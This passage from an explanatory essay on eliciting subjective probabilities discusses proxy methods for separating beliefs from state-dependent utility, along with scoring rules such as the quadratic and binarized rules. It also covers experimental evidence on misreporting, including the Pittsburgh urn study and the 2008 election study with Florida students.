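We can then infer her values from the insurance. She will pay at most $10,000 to insure against something she thinks is 90% likely, which makes sense only if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers as when he doesn't.

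Asking her to bet directly on whether her husband got the drug would bring back the problem of differing stakes. Money is worth more to her when he is well, and he is more likely to be well if he got the drug, so she values a prize that pays out in that case more than one that pays out if he got the placebo. Comparing her bets on the drug with bets on a wheel would suggest that she thought he had a 74% chance of getting it, although she knows that a coin decided. The method therefore uses the coin's 50% chance instead of inferring a probability from her bets.

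### When the proxy fails

The method needs four conditions. For any given state of her husband's health, the wife must not care which pills he had. She must think that a placebo does not change his chances, and she must believe that the coin was fair. She must also think that the drug makes some difference. If she thought it made none, both her answers would be 50%, and any value of r would solve the equation.

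Her bets can show whether she thinks the drug makes a difference, as long as she has no stake in the pills. They can't confirm the other three conditions. Like Savage, the analyst still has to make an assumption that no bet can test. But it is much easier to believe that she doesn't care which pills her husband took than that she doesn't care whether he can walk.

Tsakas compares a proxy to an instrumental variable in econometrics. To estimate how schooling affects pay, econometricians look for a variable that affects how long people stay in school but doesn't otherwise affect their pay. They can't prove that it has no other effect, but they can choose a variable for which this is plausible. An analyst of beliefs can choose a proxy in the same way. A placebo is no longer neutral if the husband might guess that he is in a trial and feel better for it. The analyst could then use a gene that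 half of all men carry and that makes recovery more likely, provided the wife doesn't know whether her husband has it. Because no placebo is involved, her overall probability of recovery is already the belief the analyst wants. A gene also works for facts that are already settled, such as whether he has a particular disease.

If the wife does have a stake in the pills, the analyst may not notice. Suppose the drug has a side effect that is expensive to treat, so a dollar is worth twice as much to her if her husband had the drug. Her probabilities are the same as before, but a prize that comes only with the placebo now appeals to her less. She is indifferent when the red zone covers about 14% of the wheel in the bets on recovery and 39% in the bets on paralysis. No weighted average of 14% and 39% is 50%, so the analyst can see that something is wrong. But if the side effect appears only in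 men who recover, the two figures are 14% and 56.25%. The equation then has a reasonable solution, and the analyst wrongly concludes that she gives her husband a 4% chance instead of 10%. A second proxy, such as the gene, would be a useful check, because the two answers should agree.

The equation also assumes that her answers obey the laws of probability, but people often react too weakly to evidence. Tsakas handles this with a formula from the economist David Grether, which allows for people giving evidence more or less weight than Bayes' rule requires. The wife thinks recovery is three times as likely with the drug (30%) as with the placebo (10%), so if her husband recovers, the odds that he had the drug should be 3 to 1. If she gives evidence half its proper weight, she will put them at √3 to 1, or about 1.7 to 1. Her answers become 37% and 53%, from which the analyst calculates a 14%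 chance of recovery with the placebo. An analyst who has measured how strongly she reacts to evidence in other tasks, such as puzzles about coloured balls, can correct for this and get back to 10%. But the correction assumes that she reacts to news about her husband as she does to evidence in those tasks.

Small errors matter most when the proxy has little effect. If the wife thinks the drug raises his chances only from 10% to 12%, her exact answers are 45.5% and 50.6%. If she rounds them to 45% and 51%, the analyst's estimate of his chances without the drug rises from 10% to 15%.

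### Experts and charlatans

Most questions have no drug trial or known gene to use as a proxy. Tsakas gives the example of a student in a contest. An analyst might use whether her opponents had extra training as a proxy, but this fails if she is a mathematician and the contest is in mathematics, because if she wins she would rather have beaten trained opponents.

He thinks an analyst can nearly always construct a proxy from evidence of uncertain reliability. Suppose the wife learns that a doctor has predicted her husband's recovery, and that the doctor is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan who guesses at random. Once she knows how her husband has fared, she has no reason to care whether the doctor is an expert. A charlatan's guess is not evidence about the recovery, so her belief if the doctor is a charlatan is her original belief.

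The wife must believe that a doctor who predicts recovery has a 50% chance of being an expert, and this is difficult to arrange. Suppose half the doctors consulted are experts, who are right 80% of the time. If she gives her husband a 10% chance of recovery, she will put the chance that an optimistic doctor is an expert rather than a charlatan at only 34%. That figure depends on the belief the analyst is trying to find. Tsakas therefore suggests picking a doctor at random from those who predicted recovery, after telling her that half of *that group* are experts.

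This repair seems to undermine the method. If half of the optimistic doctors are experts and the analyst picks one of them at random, the chance of picking an expert is 50% whether or not the husband recovers. A wife who thinks this through will answer 50% to both questions, so the equation will have no unique solution. She might still give useful answers if she accepts the 50% without asking where it came from, but then the method depends on her not thinking it through. The drug and the gene avoid this problem because each has known odds and actually affects his health.

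### Supposing that the odds are known

The weather service's 10% forecast, which separated the farmers Ruth and Tom, points to another method. An analyst who knows that Ruth has accepted it can work out from her new limit of about $18 for $100 of cover that a dollar is worth twice as much to her in a drought. The analyst can then go back to the $40 she would pay before the announcement and solve for her belief at the time:

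p × 2 × 60 = (1 − p) × 40

so p is 25%.

Nobody can give an authoritative forecast for most events people care about. In 1983, Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed using the choices people would make if they had such a forecast. Ruth says what she would pay if the chance of drought were 10%, and the analyst does the same calculation.

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, go further and suppose that a person can rank any lottery whose outcomes combine a prize with a state. Such a person could compare watching football in the stadium in the rain with watching it at home while the sun shines. They admit that it is hard to imagine actually facing this choice, but they think the comparison is conceivable because people do choose between different odds. For example, someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land has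 chosen one probability of dying over another.

One axiom ties the imaginary choices to the real ones. If two options differ only in what happens in one state, the person must rank them the same way in both settings. Karni and Schmeidler prove that the two rankings together yield a single probability, as long as the person cares about something in every state. We can also use the imaginary ranking to tell an event that someone thinks impossible from one in which prizes mean nothing to them. If Mr. Smith ignores prizes for some event when he bets, but wants them when he supposes that the event might happen, he must think it won't happen.

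The drawback is that nobody can pay people for choices they only imagine, and people may not know what they would do. In some settings, people actually face the comparison. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, study policymakers who care about both what happened to a patient and what would have happened under a different treatment. To identify these values, they require the policymaker to rank policies across different populations. For example, a policymaker whose budget covers only one of two cities must choose between populations that may respond differently to treatment.

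### Events that people can influence

Drèze's 1961 method uses people's influence over some events. Economists call this influence *moral hazard*, a term from insurance, where a policyholder may take less care to avoid a loss. Decision theorists usually assume that people have no such influence, but Baccelli gives a short proof that it can help separate beliefs from values. An example with two states shows how the method works.

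Nora manages a project and can make it either 70% or 30% likely to finish on time, with the same effort either way. Suppose a payment scheme gives her a dollars if the project is on time and b dollars if it is late. If a is larger, she aims to be on time, and the scheme is worth 0.7a + 0.3b to her. If b is larger, she aims to be late, and it is worth 0.3a + 0.7b. An analyst who watches her choose among schemes can work out both formulas without seeing her work on the project.

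Could other beliefs fit the same choices? Suppose that a dollar is worth j to her if the project is on time and k if it is late. To leave her choices unchanged, her beliefs would have to be 0.7/j and 0.3/k when she aims to be on time, and 0.3/j and 0.7/k when she drags her feet. Probabilities must add up to 1, so

0.7/j + 0.3/k = 1
0.3/j + 0.7/k = 1

The only solution is j = k = 1. Tom, the farmer who values a dollar the same in every year, can't influence the weather, so he has only one equation, 0.4/j + 0.6/k = 1. It has many solutions, including j = 1.6 and k = 0.8, which turn Tom's beliefs and values into Ruth's.

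With more states, Nora would need at least as many ways to shift the odds as there are states. The method assumes that they all take her the same effort, which Baccelli calls a major restriction. If dragging her feet bored her, the boredom would affect what each scheme is worth to her. The method also fails for any event beyond the person's control, such as the weather, the wife's case or anything that has already happened.

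Baccelli also points out that Drèze's model makes the same predictions as one in which nobody influences events. An optimist with no control over the project might think the chance of finishing on time could be anything from 30% to 70%, and judge each scheme by the most favourable figure in that range. She would make exactly the same choices as Nora, so an analyst can't tell from these choices whether a manager controls the project or is only hopeful about it.

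This is why Baccelli denies that influence over the event is necessary. The same two equations pin down the range of probabilities for the optimist and for a pessimist, who judges each scheme by the less favourable figure. But the method works only because neither of them follows expected utility. Someone who does, and who has no such influence, still has only one set of probabilities and one equation.

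### Forecasts of different quality

In *Bayesian Identification*, Lu (2019) infers beliefs from how a person's choices vary as information comes in. He proves that an analyst can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from choices made under two sources of information, if one source is strictly more informative than the other. The theorem assumes that the person follows Bayes' rule and that signals change beliefs but not tastes (*Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities*, UC Irvine's announcement of a talk by Lu).

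Ruth's case shows why the quality of information matters. Suppose she has no forecast until a forecasting service opens. In half of all years it gives the all-clear, and she rules out a drought. In the other half it raises an alarm, and she thinks a drought is 50% likely. These beliefs average 25%, which is what she believed without a forecast. The beliefs of anyone who follows Bayes' rule must average out this way, because people can't expect a forecast to move their opinion in a particular direction.

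Her maximum premiums don't average out in the same way. She paid up to $40 before, but she will pay nothing after an all-clear and up to $66.67 after an alarm, an average of $33.33. Tom's average maximum would stay at $40 under any forecast, because his maximum in dollars always equals his belief in per cent. Better information lowers the average maximum of anyone who values money more in a drought, and raises it for anyone who values money less.

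The analyst can use this gap to infer Ruth's belief. If a dollar is worth λ times as much to her in a drought, a limit of $40 implies a belief of 2/(2 + 3λ), and a limit of $66.67 implies a belief of 2/(2 + λ). Bayes' rule requires the first to be half the second. This is true only when λ is 2, so her belief without a forecast is 2/8, or 25%.

Lu also proves that one source is enough if the analyst knows how its signals depend on the state. Suppose the alarm sounds before every drought and before a third of ordinary years. If Ruth's premiums show that she hears it in half of all years, then the probability of drought, p, satisfies p + (1 − p)/3 = 0.5 and is again 25%. This reverses the clinical trial, where the wife supplies the conditional probabilities and the coin supplies the overall one.

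The method needs many observations, so, as Tsakas notes, it can't be used for one-off events such as an election or the husband's illness. Lu applies it to job hiring, loan approvals and medical advice, where one person makes many similar decisions. The calculation also assumes that the person expected each signal as often as it actually occurs. Suppose Ruth expects an alarm in half of all years but it sounds in 60% of them. Her average limit is then 0.6 × $66.67 = $40, the same as without a forecast, so the analyst mistakes her for Tom. The method can give badly wrong results for people with wrong expectations about their own information, and these are often the people whose beliefs a researcher most wants to measure.

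### Very large prizes

Jean-Yves Jaffray and Karni proposed a different approach in 1999. They assume that utility is bounded, so beyond some point extra money adds almost nothing to it. They then raise the stakes until differences between states in the value of money become negligible.

Take a farmer who thinks that drought and no drought are equally likely. A prize of x dollars has a utility of x/(x + 100) to him in a drought and x/(x + 400) otherwise. Small sums are worth four times as much to him in a drought, but both utilities approach 1 as x grows. An analyst who compares his bets on drought with bets on a wheel gets very different answers for different prizes:

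| Prize | Chance of drought inferred from his bets |
|---|---|
| $1 | 80% |
| $100 | 71% |
| $10,000 | 51% |

The answer approaches the person's true belief as the prize grows, but the experimenter has to pay enormous sums or use hypothetical prizes. Jaffray and Karni recognised this problem but said there was no alternative at the time.

Bounded utility isn't enough either, because the upper limit must also be the same in both outcomes. Suppose Mr. Smith's utility for money can rise no higher than 1 if his wife lives and 1/2 if she dies. Raising the prize will then never correct the 2/3 chance of survival inferred from his bets.

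Jaffray and Karni proposed a second mechanism for people who have financial stakes that the analyst can't see, such as a property expert who owns houses. It first measures these hidden gains and losses, then uses ordinary methods to elicit beliefs. Tsakas objects that it needs a lot of data and doesn't apply when people care about the event itself rather than money, as the wife cares about her husband's recovery.

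### Are choices enough?

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli claimed that any complete solution to the problem needs preferences that go beyond choices, such as what Ruth would pay under a forecast that nobody has issued. The methods of Drèze, Lu and Tsakas look like counterexamples, because they use only choices people can really make.

These methods aren't complete solutions, partly because each covers only some cases. More fundamentally, each relies on an assumption about values that choices alone can't test. The rescaling that turned Tom into Ruth works just as well in the clinical trial, with the four combinations of pills and health as the states. A rival analyst could insist that the wife thinks all four combinations are equally likely. He could explain every bet she makes by supposing, among other things, that when her husband recovers, a dollar is worth three times as much to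 her if he had the drug as if he didn't. This account is even consistent with her believing that the coin is fair. It is absurd, but no bet of hers would refute it. We reject it because we know that which pills he took wouldn't change the value of money to her in this way. Similarly, Lu has to assume that a forecast doesn't change what Ruth wants, and Drèze has to assume that the value of money to Nora doesn't depend on which payment scheme she has.

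Baccelli is right that choices can't provide a complete solution, if that means one that needs no untestable assumption, but hypothetical preferences can't provide one either. Suppose that in a wet spring Ruth imagines a dollar would be worth twice as much to her in a drought, but when she buys real insurance, she has in mind a drought that would make it worth three times as much. Her imaginary choices can still satisfy all of Karni and Schmeidler's axioms, because she prefers more money to less in every state in both settings. The analyst will then conclude that she believes the chance of drought is 25%, although she actually believes it is 18%.

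So Baccelli's claim doesn't give hypothetical preferences any special standing. Each of these methods relies on holding something constant, and an analyst should use the one whose assumption is most believable in the case at hand. When a suitable proxy exists, the proxy method is usually better. Mrs. Smith could use the proxy method if the hospital tossed a coin between the usual anaesthetic and a new one that her husband thought safer. Few patients would agree to that in order to learn their husbands' beliefs, so she would do better to look for a gene.

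## Guessing which urn was drawn: paying people to report their beliefs

Good proxies are rare, and most experimenters simply ask people for a probability and pay them according to what then happens. Economists call such a payment scheme a *scoring rule*, and call it *incentive compatible* if a truthful report is the person's best choice. But a paid report is itself a choice, so both values and beliefs can affect it.

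### The quadratic scoring rule

Glenn Brier proposed the oldest scoring rule in 1950. Someone reports a probability q that an event will happen and receives

- 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if it happens
- 1 − q² dollars if it doesn't

Take a woman who thinks the event 80% likely. If she reports 80%, she gets 96 cents if it happens and 36 cents if it doesn't, which is 84 cents on average. Reporting 70% would earn her 83 cents on average, and reporting 100% would earn her 80. For a person with belief p, the average payment is

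1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it reduces the average payment unless q equals p, so anyone who wants the highest average payment should report their true belief. The squares are essential because a rule that paid q dollars if the event happened and 1 − q if it didn't would reward her, and everyone else who thought the event more likely than not, for reporting 100%.

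In 1971 Savage explained such rules as menus of bets. In the course notes *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy (2026), an economist at Ohio State University, builds the menu step by step. The first menu offers $100 if the event happens or $100 if it doesn't, and the choice shows whether the person thinks the event more likely than not. The second menu adds a sure $75. Risk-neutral people take the sure sum if their belief lies between 25% and 75%, so the choice sorts them into three groups. More bets make finer groups, and the quadratic rule has a bet for every possible probability.

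The boundaries between the groups depend on people's attitudes to risk. Someone with square-root utility will take the sure $75 unless they think one of the two outcomes is more than 87% likely. The quadratic rule has the same problem. If the woman who believes 80% has square-root utility, a truthful report gives her an expected utility of 0.8 × √0.96 + 0.2 × √0.36 = 0.904. Reporting 74% gives her 0.8 × √0.9324 + 0.2 × √0.4524 = 0.907, which is about the highest she can get. A risk-neutral person who believes 74% would give the same report, so an analyst who sees "74%" cannot tell whether the person is cautious or just less confident.

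### Paying in chances of a prize

Savage suggested two remedies. One is to keep the payments tiny, since almost nobody is risk-averse over a few cents, although a few cents also give people little reason to think. The other is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, an idea that the statistician Cedric Smith had published in 1961. (Researchers can also measure a person's utility separately and correct the report afterwards.)

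*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) made the second remedy popular. The person reports q, and the experimenter calculates an error, which is (1 − q)² if the event happened and q² if it didn't. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the person wins a prize, say $8, if the number is larger than the error. The chance of winning is therefore 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happened and 1 − q² if it didn't. These are the same formulas as before, but they now give chances instead of dollars.

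The person receives either $8 or nothing. If w is the overall chance of winning, expected utility is w × u($8) + (1 − w) × u($0), which rises with w whatever the shape of u between $0 and $8. So the woman with square-root utility should now report 80%. Hossain and Okui found that people's reports were closer to the true probability under this rule than under the quadratic one, and Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same when each participant faced only one of the two rules.

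The binarized rule still rests on two assumptions. The first is that people maximise their overall chance of winning. If the woman believes there is an 80% chance that the rule will give her a 96% chance of winning, and a 20% chance that it will give her a 36% chance, she must treat this as a single 84% chance of winning. Healy notes that in other kinds of experiment people often don't combine chances this way.

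The second assumption is that the prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens. Suppose Ruth believes a drought is 25% likely and values $8 twice as much in a drought as otherwise. Her best report is q = 40%, which maximises 0.25 × 2 × [1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.75 × [1 − q²]. The binarized rule corrects for the curvature of utility but not for differences in the prize's value between states, so people with a stake in the event still need a method such as a proxy.

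The first assumption is easier to drop. Healy recommends a *price list*, a version of the BDM method, named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. In each of a hundred rows, the person chooses between $8 if the event happens and a known chance of $8, which rises from 1% in row 1 to 100% in row 100. The experimenter pays for one row, picked at random. Someone who thinks the event is 80% likely should switch from the event to the known chance at about row 80, because switching anywhere else gives them an option they like less in some rows. Anscombe and Aumann made the same comparison with a roulette wheel, so Ruth would switch at 40%.

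### Two urns in Pittsburgh

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule by asking people a question they already knew the answer to. They showed students at the University of Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn, and told them that a random draw would select the red one with a chance of 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. They then asked how likely it was that the red urn had been selected. Each student answered ten such questions for a chance of winning $8, and had no reason to care about an urn's colour.

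For a student told that the chance is 80%, the rule works as follows:

| Report | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The experimenters told all the students that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. They varied only what else the students learned about the payment, in five groups of about 60:

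- The *information* group saw the two chances of winning change on the screen as they moved a slider, and after each round learned the chance they had earned.
- The *calculator* group saw all this and could also work out the overall chance of winning for any belief and any report.
- The *no-information* group got only the general assurance.
- The *feedback* group started with the same assurance, but learned after each round the chance they had earned.
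- The *description* group got the assurance and a short account of how random numbers would decide the prize, without figures.

Danz and colleagues counted any report that differed from the announced chance as false.

| Group | False reports when the chance was 50% | False reports at other chances | Of all reports at other chances, false and closer to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 25% | 53% | 28% |
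| Calculator | 22% | 40% | 17% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 24% | 20% | 3% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 26% | 41% | 9% |
| Description | 20% | 28% | 11% |
| No information | 24% | 20% | 6% |

The information group, which saw what each report would pay but had no calculator, was the least truthful overall. Only 15% of its members reported the announced chance in all ten rounds, compared with half of the no-information group. False reports in the information group were off by 17 percentage points on average, too much to be slips of the slider.

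The payment table may explain this. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, but raises the chance from 36% to 51% if the less likely urn was drawn. Some students wrote afterwards that they had reported 50% or close to it because that gave them a 75% chance whichever urn was drawn. Danz and colleagues estimate that, at chances other than 50%, about 38% of the information group's false reports came from the task itself, since the no-information group made them too. They attribute another 25% to trouble combining the chances, which the calculator fixed, and the remaining 37% to something else about the incentives. A separate test of the students' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

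False reports in the feedback group rose as the students learned how the payment worked, but most of the increase came from reports that were too extreme, such as 10% when the chance was 20%. This supports the account's claim that information about the payment disturbs people's answers, but is weaker evidence that the information always pulls answers toward the middle.

In another test, the experimenters did not ask about beliefs. They offered 162 people the eleven possible pairs of chances as pairs of lottery tickets, one red and one blue, and told them how likely it was that the red ticket would count. When this was 20%, about half chose a pair with more equal chances than the best one, and another fifth chose a more extreme pair. When it was 30%, 38% and 19% did so. An analyst who read these choices as reports of belief would have concluded that most people held the wrong probability,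 although they had just been told the right one. The analyst would again have mistaken a preference for a belief, this time a taste for similar chances in both states rather than risk aversion over dollars.

The quadratic rule did no better. When the chance was not 50%, giving people information about the rule's payments raised the share of false reports from about 26% to 39%. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) later reviewed such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

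### Confidence or a taste for competition

These distortions can change a study's conclusions. In 2007 Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund had people add up two-digit numbers, then let them choose between a fixed payment per sum and a tournament that paid only the best of four. Men entered the tournament more often than women who performed equally well. Part of this gap came from beliefs, because the men were more confident of winning. The rest looked like a difference in values, with men liking competition more.

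Danz and colleagues repeated the study online with students from the University of California, Santa Barbara. They used the binarized rule to ask each student how likely they were to have ranked first, second, third or fourth. Only half the students saw the payment figures.

Without the figures, women rated their chance of having come first 15 points lower than men with the same performance. Controlling for this belief cut the gender gap in entering the tournament from 26 points to 15. With the figures, the men's reports moved towards the middle and the gap in confidence shrank to a statistically insignificant 4 points. Controlling for beliefs then barely changed the entry gap, which was 36 points before and 38 after. A researcher with only the second set of data would conclude that confidence played no part in the entry gap and attribute all of it to a taste for competition.

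The two halves had only 74 and 68 participants, and the difference between a 15-point and a 4-point gap is about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could have produced it. But a larger study by Recalde and Vesterlund, with 263 participants, supports the result from the version without the figures. It used the original 2007 question, which paid people for guessing their own rank, and also found that women were less confident and that confidence explained part of the gap.

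### Other laboratories

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the Pittsburgh data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. Their reanalysis checks the calculations, but testing whether the effect is general requires new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to recruit 140 people at a conference for such a test but recruited only 8.

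Healy and Kagel ran new experiments, and their results disagree with Pittsburgh's. They had pairs of people agree on a report through a chat window, then read the chats for signs of manipulation. Of about sixty pairs under the binarized rule, twelve either tried out the payment figures or departed from a belief they had stated. Only two departed from a stated belief, and the pairs mostly tried out the figures when they didn't know the answer. Among people who worked alone and saw the payment details, 97% answered correctly when the right answer was 60%, and 85% did when it was 50%, compared with 92% and 94% of those who saw no payment details.

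Healy suspects that the Pittsburgh results were affected by the slider, which makes it hard to hit an exact number, and by the changing payment figures beside it. Every Pittsburgh group used a slider, so the slider alone can't explain why the groups differed, but the changing figures might. Healy and Kagel's two easy questions were also a mild test, because Danz and colleagues found a stronger pull toward the middle at 20% and 80% than at 30% and 70%, and 60% is even closer to the middle.

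Healy and Kagel also tried the rule that pays q or 1 − q, under which anyone who thinks an event more likely than not should report 100%. In their preliminary results, only one of more than thirty participants mentioned this in the chat, and that participant's partner dismissed the idea. If people don't exploit a rule that rewards lying, their honest reports under the binarized rule may have little to do with its reward for honesty.

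Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, paid 470 Americans online using a flat fee, the binarized rule or a version of BDM. On questions about dice and similar devices, the three methods were equally accurate on average, though the binarized rule and BDM both helped less-educated participants. On questions of fact, such as whether West Virginia belonged to the Confederacy, people on the flat fee answered exactly 50% most often, and those under the binarized rule did so least often. This is the opposite of the Pittsburgh pattern, probably because people in Pittsburgh answered 50% to protect their chances, while people in the online survey often did so to avoid thinking.

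A newer study is harder on the paid methods. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that both took more time and effort than simply asking, and that both made reports less accurate, the binarized rule more so. Skill with probabilities reduced errors under BDM but not under the binarized rule, according to the 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*

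### Hedging

People in experiments usually earn money from something besides their report, and the two payments can interact. Suppose the woman who thinks red is 80% likely has square-root utility and already holds a ticket that pays $8 if the urn is red. Winning another $8 for her report would add √16 − √8 = 1.17 to her utility if the urn is red and √8 = 2.83 if it is blue. Under the binarized rule, her best report is now 62%, because she wants the prize more if the urn is blue and her ticket pays nothing. An expert on house prices who owns houses has a similar stake in the outcome.

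Experimenters can prevent this by choosing at random whether to pay for the ticket or the report, so that she never collects both. How often people hedge when they can is less clear. Healy lists a 2010 study by Blanco and colleagues as finding no hedging in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, while Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, cite the same study as evidence that people hedge in some problems.

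### When the question changes the decision

Random payment doesn't help if people can change the event they are reporting on. Pęski and Stewart give the example of a multiple-choice question followed by "How likely is it that your answer was right?" Suppose there are four answers, one is obviously wrong and the other three seem equally likely. A right answer earns $1, and the quadratic rule pays up to $5 for the report. Someone who picks a plausible answer and reports a one-third chance expects to earn $0.33 + $5 × (1 − 2/9) = $4.22, while someone who deliberately picks the obviously wrong answer and reports 0% gets $5 for certain.

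The quadratic rule rewards people for being certain that their answer is wrong as well as for being certain that it is right. A price list avoids this. If p is the chance that the answer is right, a truthful person wins the list's prize with probability (1 + p²)/2, which is 1/2 when the answer is sure to be wrong and rises with p. The answer most likely to be right therefore also gives the best chance of winning the prize.

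Pęski and Stewart work out which questions a researcher can pay for without distorting the decision, whatever the person believes. The researcher can always ask what payoff the person expects from the decision. In the quiz, where a right answer earns a fixed sum, this amounts to asking for the chance of being right. But on a test with several questions, no payment scheme works for "How likely is it that your score is above the cutoff?"

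Suppose two true-or-false questions both depend on one fact, which a student thinks is 51% likely to be true. Answering both as if the fact is true gives the highest expected score, 1.02 out of 2, while answering one each way guarantees a score of exactly 1. If the researcher pays more for confidence in getting at least one right, the student has a reason to split the answers. A very small payment is enough, because splitting lowers the expected score by only 0.02. Paying more for low confidence would create other temptations.

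Pęski and Stewart conclude that most of the confidence questions in past experiments have this flaw, including the 2007 question about rank, since someone sure of losing the tournament could do badly on purpose and collect the bonus for guessing last place. They recommend asking people what they expect to earn. They assume that people understand the payment scheme, so the Pittsburgh students' trouble with the figures applies here too. Asking can also affect people's behaviour even when they make no such calculation. Healy's survey includes two experiments on contributing to a common fund, and asking for beliefs lowered contributions in one and raised them in the other.

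### What payment adds to simply asking

The main reasons to pay people for their reports are to encourage effort and to counter motives for misreporting. In the studies Healy collects, payment often makes reports less noisy and more accurate, and people fall back less on answers of 50% or 100%. Payment also reduced overconfidence when firms forecast their own revenue, and it can outweigh other reasons to misreport, such as a salesperson's wish to sound confident. But several studies found no benefit, and in one of them, unpaid people were more likely to give probabilities for an event and its opposite that added up to 100%.

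A researcher who does want to pay can ask a coarser question. Danz and colleagues suggest paying people to name the most likely outcome, or to say whether a probability is above a cutoff that matters for the theory. A wrong answer usually costs participants more than a 10-point error does under the binarized rule, and they have less room to hedge.

Payment helps least when the person has a stake in the event. If the downhearted Mr. Smith were paid under the binarized rule, he would report the same two chances in three that his bets indicated. If his wife just asks him, his answer doesn't depend on how much he values money. He might still want to reassure her, but no scoring rule would remove that wish, and an $8 prize is unlikely to outweigh it.

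## Lotteries with known odds: measuring utility first, then beliefs

A researcher can use lotteries with known odds to measure a person's attitude to risk, then correct the person's reported beliefs for it. This removes the need for a payment scheme that works whatever that attitude is. If one person prefers a sure $40 to a fair coin toss for $100 and another prefers the toss, they presumably agree about the coin, so they must value money differently.

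A coin toss for $1 distinguishes the woman with square-root utility, who believes 80% but reports 74%, from a risk-neutral person who believes 74%. The risk-neutral person will swap the toss for as little as 50 cents, while the woman will accept as little as 25 cents, because √0.25 is half of √1.

The researcher can then work backwards from her report. Raising a report q slightly increases her payment if the event happens, in proportion to 1 − q, and reduces it if the event doesn't happen, in proportion to q. At her best report these effects balance:

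p × (1 − q) × (worth of an extra cent if it happens) = (1 − p) × q × (worth of an extra cent if it doesn't)

A report of 74% pays 93 cents if the event happens and 45 cents if it doesn't. With square-root utility, an extra cent is worth 0.70 times as much to her at 93 cents as at 45. If p is her probability for the event, then p × 0.26 × 0.70 = (1 − p) × 0.74, so p is 80%.

### Florida students and the 2008 election

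*Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, working paper 2010, journal article 2014) applied this logic to 140 students at the University of Central Florida in the week before the 2008 presidential election. The students reported how likely four events were. One was that a randomly chosen man would outscore a randomly chosen woman on the Eyes Test, which measures how well people judge what others are thinking or feeling from pictures of their eyes. The others were that a Democrat would win the presidency, that the winner would lead the popular vote by at least 5 points, and that the lead would be at least 10 points.

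Half the students faced the quadratic rule, and the other half faced the linear rule, which paid q or 1 − q times $100. Everyone then made 45 choices between lotteries with stated odds. Both tasks had prizes between $0 and $100, because risk attitudes measured over a few cents might not apply to $100.

Andersen and colleagues estimated utility and beliefs together by finding the utility function and beliefs that made all the students' choices most probable, allowing for some error in each choice. The lotteries identify the utility function because choices between them don't depend on the students' unknown beliefs. Estimating everything at once also includes the uncertainty about utility in the standard errors of the beliefs. In one version of the model, the estimated belief in a 5-point lead has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points, which falls to 5.4 if the analyst treats the estimated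 attitude to risk as exact.

The students disliked risk. The estimates imply that a typical student would have swapped a 50% chance of $100 for a little under $30.

| Event | Average report | Belief, assuming expected utility | Belief, allowing for probability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man outscores woman | 43% | 42% | 42% |
| Democrat wins | 71% | 80% | 93% |
| Lead of 5 points or more | 59% | 62% | 65% |
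| Lead of 10 points or more | 28% | 18% | 5% |

The equation above roughly reproduces the figure of 80%. A report of 71% under the quadratic rule pays $91.59 if the Democrat wins and $49.59 otherwise. With the estimated utility function, an extra dollar is worth about 0.65 times as much at the higher sum as at the lower, which gives a belief of 79%. This is more plausible than 71%, since prices on the Iowa prediction market that week implied a chance of about 85%.

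Reports under the linear rule give a reason to doubt the correction. The students' estimated aversion to risk is mild enough that the linear rule should push their reports away from 50%, although Andersen and colleagues expected aversion to risk to pull reports towards 50% under both rules. Someone with the estimated utility function who believes 75% should report about 68% under the quadratic rule and about 88% under the linear one. But the two groups' average reports on a Democratic win were 69% and 74%, and on each of the other events they were within a point of each other. Students who answer almost the same under both rules probably aren't balancing the payments as the correction assumes. Healy and Kagel found that their participants hardly noticed that a linear rule rewards lying, which supports this. If the students were reporting what they thought, the correction moved the estimates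 away from their beliefs.

### Weighting known odds

The last column of the table allows for *probability weighting*, which means acting on a known chance as if it were a different one. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it part of their prospect theory in 1979. In the version that Andersen and colleagues fitted, a 50% chance of the better prize counts as 61%. This model explained the lottery choices significantly better than expected utility did, and it raised the estimated belief in a Democratic win from 80% to 93%, though with a standard error of 9 points. So even when the odds are known, the estimate of a person's utility depends on the analyst's model of how people respond to them.

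Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, asked people to report probabilities under the quadratic rule for events with known odds as well as uncertain ones, which let them correct the reports without choosing a model of utility and weighting. If someone reports 61% when the true chance is 75%, a report of 61% on an uncertain event indicates a belief of 75%, whatever mixture of utility and weighting caused the distortion. An analyst who knew that this person had square-root utility but ignored the weighting would have inferred only 64%.

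### Inverting one report

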